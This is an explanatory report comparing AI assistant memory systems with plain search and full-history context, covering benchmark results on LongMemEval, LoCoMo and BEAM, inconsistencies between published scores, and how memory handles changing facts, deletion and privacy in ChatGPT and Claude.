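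Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has gathered, correct or dismiss details, and choose which subjects it brings up and when. OpenAI tested the new system on recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time, and compared it with the two earlier versions. These comparisons can show progress, but not whether a plain search of old chats would have done as well.

Claude's memory became available to all users, including those on the free plan, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. The first version kept a running summary of details such as a user's job and preferred style of reply. mythos.one, an unofficial guide, reports that Claude used to rebuild this summary every 24 hours but now reads and writes separate entries during a chat. Each project has its own memory, which keeps work for one client out of chats about another. Claude can also search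 past chats when a user refers to one, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

Stored notes need much less space than a full record. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats the earlier example, in which notes fill half of a million-token window in 50 days, as close to a worst case. With a tenth as many notes a day, the same space would last more than a year.

### Memory systems against the whole history

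The simplest alternative to a memory system is to put every past chat in the window. Two widely used benchmarks, LongMemEval and LoCoMo, can be used to compare these approaches. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 50 chat sessions. LoCoMo has ten long conversations and nearly 2,000 questions. *Beyond the Context Window* reports an average of 101,601 tokens per history for LongMemEval and 15,966 for LoCoMo. Histories this long fit easily in a million-token window, so the benchmarks test whether memory improves accuracy or saves money when space is not a problem.

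The largest comparison is by He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, a different paper from *MemoryTax*. They ran 11 memory systems on three models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, ran six systems on one fairly small model. Both also tested plain search, which fetches passages from the raw chats without rewriting them. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), *ZenBrain* (2026) and *MoM* (2026) each compare a new system with the whole history. These are the results on LongMemEval, in per cent correct:

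| Test | Model that answered | Whole history | Best plain search | Memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0 | 90.0 | 63.0 to 84.0 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4 | 81.4 | 58.8 to 79.4 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 72.2 | 31.8 to 71.0 |
| *Beyond the Context Window* | GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | – | 49.0 |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 | – | 59.4 and 65.6 |
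| *ZenBrain* | GPT-4o mini | 52.2 | – | 47.7 |
| *MoM* | A model with a 262,000-token window | 27.0 | – | 45.8 and 52.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 22.2 | 78.0 | 46.4 to 64.0 |

No memory system beat giving GPT-5.6 Luna the whole history, and two equalled it. With the smaller Qwen models, most systems did better than the whole history, sometimes by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues kept only the latest 100,000 tokens of each history, but that would have removed little from most histories and can't explain a score of 22.2. In *MoM*, every history fitted in the window and the model still answered only 27 per cent of questions correctly, so its difficulty was in using the text.

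Plain search is harder for a memory system to beat than the whole history is. It outscored both the whole history and every memory system in all four tests that included it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.8 per cent when He and colleagues gave it only the passages that held the answer. It scored almost nine points lower when it read the whole history, and plain search recovered six of those points.

Systems that rewrite chats into facts seem to lose too much information. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Mem0 reduced about 101,600 tokens of conversation to 2,909 tokens of facts. He and colleagues traced sampled facts into the stored memories and found that MemoryOS kept about 98 per cent of them intact, PlugMem about 80 per cent and Memory-R2 about 73 per cent. Surviving facts could also become harder to find because a system had split them up, mixed them with other material or reworded them. Zhou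 and colleagues confirmed both problems by giving the model the right stored entries directly, and found that building the memory could take hours per conversation.

Memory systems answered some questions that search missed, and the ranking of methods changes on harder tests. On MINT-Eval, where questions may require combining several pieces of a history, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 39.7 per cent with the whole history, 38.4 with the best memory system and 34.5 with search. He and colleagues ran only a tenth of that benchmark, so the small gap between the whole history and the best memory system may be due to chance.

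Shorter inputs cost less. *ZenBrain*'s system gave GPT-4o mini about 960 tokens per question, compared with about 105,600 for the whole history. Using the whole history raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Neither count includes the tokens used to build the memory.

The strongest evidence for managed memory comes from tasks in which an agent has to act on what it learned earlier. In MemoryArena, agents do linked jobs over several sessions, such as planning around preferences from a previous session. According to Du, agents with a memory system completed over 80 per cent of the tasks, while a model that relied on a long window completed about 45 per cent. Histories in that benchmark start at around 40,000 tokens, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the gap.

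### Why published scores disagree

Scores for memory systems usually come from the companies and researchers who build them, and outside tests often contradict them. *MemMachine* (2026), which presents one such system, argues that memory works better than giving the model the whole history, even on LoCoMo's short chats, based on results from the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark. *Beyond the Context Window* found the reverse with the newer GPT-5-mini, which scored 92.85 per cent with the whole history and 57.68 per cent with the memory system Mem0.

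Scores for the same product also vary from one evaluation to another. Mem0 got 49.0, 57.0 and 59.4 per cent on LongMemEval in three of the studies above. A-Mem got 84.0 per cent when GPT-5.6 Luna answered and 47.4 per cent when Qwen3-30B did, though the prompts and search settings also differed. *WhenLoss* (2026) notes that none of the published systems it tested came with official code for running LongMemEval, so each research team has to build its own version of the test.

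The choice of baseline can determine whether a memory system beats plain search. When Zhou and colleagues used an older model to match questions with chat messages, plain search scored 63.2 per cent, slightly below the 64.0 scored by LightMem, a memory system. A better matching model raised plain search to 78.0. Many papers on memory compare their systems mainly with other memory systems and leave out plain search or describe it incompletely, according to He and colleagues.

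A benchmark's in-window method may also be much weaker than giving the model the whole conversation. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared five methods using a small model with seven billion parameters. On LoCoMo, a searchable store of old messages found the right session 57 per cent of the time, while recent messages, summaries and a graph of names each found it less than 1 per cent of the time. But the in-window method kept only the latest 16 messages, even though LoCoMo's conversations average about 16,000 tokens, which many models could have read whole. Even with the searchable store, the model's answers shared few words with the correct ones, scoring 0.112 out of 1.

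### Histories longer than a million tokens

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark of 100 generated conversations of between 100,000 and ten million tokens, with 20 questions on each. One of the models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, has a million-token window, so at ten million tokens it received only the latest part of the conversation that fitted. The researchers' own system, LIGHT, combines a search of old messages with the most recent turns and a running set of notes.

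Some of the questions cannot be answered from the conversation, and the model should decline them. These questions account for much of the advantage of search, so the last two columns, calculated from the published scores, leave them out. Scores are out of 100.

| Length of conversation | Whole history | Search | LIGHT | Whole history, answerable questions | Search, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
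| 100,000 tokens | 24.0 | 32.3 | 35.8 | 24 | 27 |
| 500,000 | 28.3 | 33.0 | 35.9 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 million | 25.9 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 million | 10.4 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 11 | 20 |

In conversations of up to a million tokens, search had no clear advantage on answerable questions. At ten million tokens, it scored nearly twice as high as giving the model only the latest part of the conversation. All the scores are low, and the models are much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models would probably do better within the window, but they would still lack the nine tenths of a ten-million-token conversation that falls outside it.

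LongMemEval has a longer version with about 475 sessions per question. On that version, a system that merged duplicates and dropped old entries did about as well as plain search (*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, 2026).

Wu and colleagues' LongMemEval-V2 is longer still. Its questions concern what an experienced worker would know about a website, such as which steps a job requires and which errors keep recurring. Each question comes with the records of about 100 earlier agent runs (some 25 million tokens) or about 500 runs (some 115 million). No model can read that much in one call, so there is no score for the whole history. In the closest test, GPT-5.4 mini received only the runs that held the answer and got 65.3 per cent of questions right. Its errors arose partly because even those runs could exceed its window.

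The best plain search answered 48.5 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's Codex agent, searching the records as files, answered 69.3 per cent but took about three minutes per question. Wu and colleagues then gave a coding agent instructions and helper programs suited to the records, which raised accuracy to 72.5 per cent and cut the time by about a third.

### Changing facts and deleting them

A user's record grows, but it also goes out of date. Du gives the example of an assistant that sends a birthday card to a former partner's old address. Keeping the whole history would preserve both addresses, and the model would have to work out which is current. A memory system can replace the old address, record the date and source of each fact, and flag contradictions. For instance, once a user's trip to Singapore is over, OpenAI's dreaming updates the note about it from an upcoming trip to a past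 one.

The benchmarks give little sign that memory systems do best at updating facts, although they should. On 72 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, Zhou and colleagues' best plain search scored 88.9 per cent and the best memory system 79.2. On BEAM's questions about contradictory statements, every method scored below 6 out of 100 at every conversation length. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* introduces StateMem, a system for following changing facts, which came within a point of the score achieved with the whole history on LongMemEval.

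When a user deletes a chat from a plain archive, the program only has to discard any cache it built from that chat. A memory system must also find and delete whatever it derived from the chat, including inferences the user never stated. Du notes that only one of four recent benchmarks tests whether systems forget what they should, and most systems fail it.

Privacy is a stronger argument for selecting what the model reads. If a program loaded every past chat, a model asked to suggest a restaurant would also read conversations about illness or debt, and might mention them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* rules out storing government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status in Claude's memory. Claude saves other sensitive topics only if the user turns that setting on. In companies, administrators decide whether memory is available,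 and each employee then has to switch it on. Users on any plan can also open an incognito chat, which Claude leaves out of later searches.
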